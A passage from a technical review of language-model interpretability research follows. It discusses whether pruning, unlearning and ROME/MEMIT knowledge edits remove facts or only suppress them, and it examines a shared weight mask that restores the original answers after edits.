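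More recent work on pruning has the same limitation. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), fine-tuning restored much of the mathematical and coding ability that models lost when their task-specific neurons were removed. After fine-tuning, a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters did better at 10% or 15% pruning than at 5%. In *Small LLMs* (2026), pruning half of one model raised its perplexity on WikiText-2 to 36,761.5, yet after retraining on 50 billion tokens it performed about as well as models pruned by other methods. Perplexity just after a removal is therefore a poor guide to what further training can restore, although training on 50 billion tokens can also teach a model a great deal from scratch.

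A better test leaves the answers out of the retraining data. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) tries to erase a concept from a model, then fine-tunes the model on paragraphs about the concept that omit the answers to the test questions. It treats any recovery in accuracy as a sign that the information was suppressed rather than removed. With two existing erasure methods, accuracy on 18 concepts recovered and levelled off after two passes through the text.

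*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a similar test of PISCES, a method that edits the parameters thought to encode a concept. After retraining, a Gemma model edited with PISCES answered 51.5% of the questions about the erased concepts, compared with 85.4% for the next most effective method. A Llama model edited with PISCES answered 65.4%. This fits Boglioni and colleagues' finding that changes confined to the true location made email addresses harder to recover. But the test can't show that the rest of the knowledge is gone, because retraining on a different text or for longer might bring back more.

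Retraining a model on some forgotten facts can also restore others. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), researchers made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model forget a set of facts, then retrained it on 10% or 30% of them. Accuracy on the rest recovered substantially. This is hard to explain if unlearning had removed each fact separately, but easier if it had mainly taught the model not to answer questions about the facts.

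*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines how weights move during recovery in networks that had learned logical clauses. Training on unrelated clauses could bring back an erased clause, and the weights moved almost entirely along the line they had followed during the erasure, a pattern random drift would not produce. A weight mask takes the removed weights from their original values to zero, so the equivalent recovery would move those weights back toward their original values. This is another reason to keep them at zero when testing what the remaining weights still hold.

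These studies suggest a more informative version of the GPT-2 experiment. Researchers could remove the subnetwork for a group of facts, hold its weights at zero, and fine-tune the remaining model on text that covers the same subjects but omits those facts. They would fine-tune a small model that had never been trained on the facts on the same text. If only the masked model could then produce the facts, the knowledge must have survived the mask.

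### Two ways to edit a fact

Knowledge editing offers another way to look for suppressed facts, because researchers can try to bring back the answer that an edit replaced.

ROME, which Meng and colleagues based on their causal traces, changes one MLP matrix so that it returns a new output *v*\* for the subject's input *k*\*. It computes *k*\* by placing the subject after each of 50 short random texts and averaging the layer's neuron activations at the subject's last token. It finds *v*\* by gradient descent, searching for an output that makes the new answer likely but changes little about what the model predicts after "[subject] is a".

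MEMIT, a later method, spreads the change over several neighbouring layers (13 to 17 in GPT-2 XL) and can insert many facts at once.

Suppose an edit makes the model complete "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium". The edit might have overwritten the old association or only suppressed it. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a mask that removes some of the edited matrix's weights so that the model prefers "radium" again. They used a single mask for thousands of different edits.

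### Training one mask for thousands of edits

In the notation used for the GPT-2 masks, where a one marks a weight to remove, the masked matrix is (1 − *m*) ⊙ *Ŵ*. If *r* is the share of weights removed, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 3.26\,D_{\text{KL}} + \max(0,\ r - 0.10) + \max\!\left(0,\ 3 - \ln\frac{P_{\text{old}}}{P_{\text{new}}}\right).$$

The first term compares the masked model's predictions with those of the model before the edit. The last term is 3 when the old answer ("radium") and the new one ("krypton") are equally likely, 0.7 when the old answer is ten times as likely, and zero once it is about 20 times as likely (e³ ≈ 20).

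The middle term penalizes only masks that remove more than 10% of the weights, so shrinking a mask below that limit does not reduce the loss from this term. Two of the ROME masks remove exactly 10.0%, which reflects the limit rather than the number of weights an edit needs. In GPT-2 XL, the limit is about a million weights.

For ROME, Holmov and colleagues trained the mask on 3,000 edits from ten relations. Each edit has its own edited matrix, so the program swaps in the matching one before applying the shared mask. They tested the mask on 1,700 other edits from the same relations. For MEMIT, they inserted 1,000 facts together, trained the mask on the last edited layer, and tested it on 1,000 other facts.

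| Method and model | Weights removed | Old answer preferred, training edits | Old answer preferred, unseen edits | Original top prediction restored, unseen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
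| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

Before masking, the edited models preferred the old answer in at most 7.2% of cases. The percentages for MEMIT refer to one layer, so in GPT-2 XL the mask removes only 0.9% of all the weights MEMIT edited.

The masks also worked on ten relations that were absent from training, but less reliably in LLaMA. With ROME, the old answer again became more likely than the new one in 77% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA. A mask that removed the edit but left the two answers equally likely would score about 50%, so 59% is weak evidence that the original knowledge was recovered. The last column of the table is better evidence, because a damaged model would rarely produce the original top prediction by chance.

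The mask's side effects vary. ROME's edits raised GPT-2 XL's average perplexity on ordinary text from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask brought it down to 25.7. In LLaMA, MEMIT's edits raised perplexity from 9.5 to 10.8, and the mask raised it further to 12.5.

### Do the old facts survive?

Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress old facts without erasing them. To see how, they measured how much each sublayer adds to an answer's score. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to a single layer's contribution.

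In GPT-2 XL, the MLP layer that ROME edits adds 4.55 to the score of the new answer, 35 times as much as it adds to the old answer in the original model (0.13). The attention sublayers after it also add much more than usual, while the later MLP layers behave much as they did before. In LLaMA, the edited layer's contribution changes little, but attention adds far more in layers 19 to 21. MEMIT produces a similar pattern, and in both models the mask removes most or all of the excess. Holmov and colleagues call the excess "overattention" and consider it the mechanism that makes an edit succeed.

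The measurements don't show that later layers attend more to the subject. An attention head's contribution can grow because the head gives a token more weight, or because it copies a stronger signal from the token at the same weight. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers retrieve information and attention then carries it to the end of the prompt, so a much stronger MLP output should lead to larger attention contributions in later layers. Comparing the attention weights before and after an edit would separate the two explanations.

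The old answers survive whichever explanation is right, and a comparison with simpler pruning methods gives more direct evidence of this. In GPT-2 XL, setting about the largest 40% of the weights in the edited matrix to zero also reversed about 90% of the edits. Doing so must also destroy much of what the matrix did before the edit. If the model can return the old answers without those four million weights, it can't have depended on them heavily for those answers. This fits Hase and colleagues' suggestion that an edit in one layer can override information that accumulates in others.

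But the old answer isn't always something the model knew. Before any edit, the old answers had an average probability of 4.5% in GPT-2 XL and about 0.0025% in LLaMA. For many of these prompts, the original model would not have given the correct answer, so the mask restores the model's earlier behaviour, including its mistakes. Repeating the test with only the facts that each model completed correctly would show more clearly how much knowledge survives.

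### Applying the mask before the edit

Holmov and colleagues also kept the mask active while ROME made new edits. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%, with similar drops across relations. They conclude that the edits need the weights the mask removes, and suggest that such a mask could protect published models against unwanted edits.

The drop shows that the mask interferes with ROME, but not that editing is impossible without those weights. More than a third of the edits still worked with the trained mask in place. ROME calculates its change to the matrix with a formula that assumes the whole matrix is in use. If the mask removes a tenth of the matrix, the output for the subject will generally miss the intended *v*\*, and the edit may fail for that reason alone. A method that accounted for the missing weights might succeed much more often. Testing random masks of the same size would show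 how much of the drop comes from removing these particular weights.

### What a shared mask means for masks of single facts

Holmov and colleagues applied the same mask to other edits and found that the weights weren't specific to one edit. If they had trained a separate mask for each edit and tested it only on that edit, every mask could have looked like the subnetwork of one particular fact. The masks for GPT-2 small need the same check. For example, applying the "location" mask alone to the "communication" facts would show whether it also suppresses them.

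The shared mask doesn't rule out fact-specific masks. Its loss has no term for keeping other edits in place, so training didn't favor a mask that reverses one edit and spares the rest. Bayazit and colleagues did include a term for preserving their control facts, and in GPT-2 small their masks hardly changed average perplexity on those facts. Those masks therefore can't be as general as the one for edits. Researchers could test whether edits can be separated too by inserting many facts with MEMIT and training a mask to reverse one while preserving the others.

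The shared mask is also evidence that a mask's position can be a misleading guide to where an edit is stored, because the true location of a ROME edit is known. The edit consists entirely of changes to one matrix, yet the mask mostly removes weights that ROME barely altered. In GPT-2 XL, the changes to these weights are about a tenth as large as the average. Removing the 30% of weights that ROME changed most also reverses over 90% of the edits. Two quite different selections of weights can therefore undo the same edit, and the trained mask does so mainly by deleting weight values that predate it.

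The pattern of removed weights suggests how this might work. In GPT-2 XL, the mask removes few weights from most of the matrix's 1,600 outputs, but over 40% from each of the five it prunes most heavily, and nearly 75% from one of them. If every edit relies on some of the same outputs to produce its answer, weakening those outputs would reverse many edits, whatever the facts are about.

Some similarity between edits is expected, because ROME writes each one into the same matrix, at the same position in the prompt and with the same formula, and makes it strong enough to override the rest of the model. Ordinary training doesn't force facts into one matrix. A mask that reverses edits shows how these methods override an answer, but not where the original fact is, since it may be stored in many other weights that neither the edit nor the mask changes.
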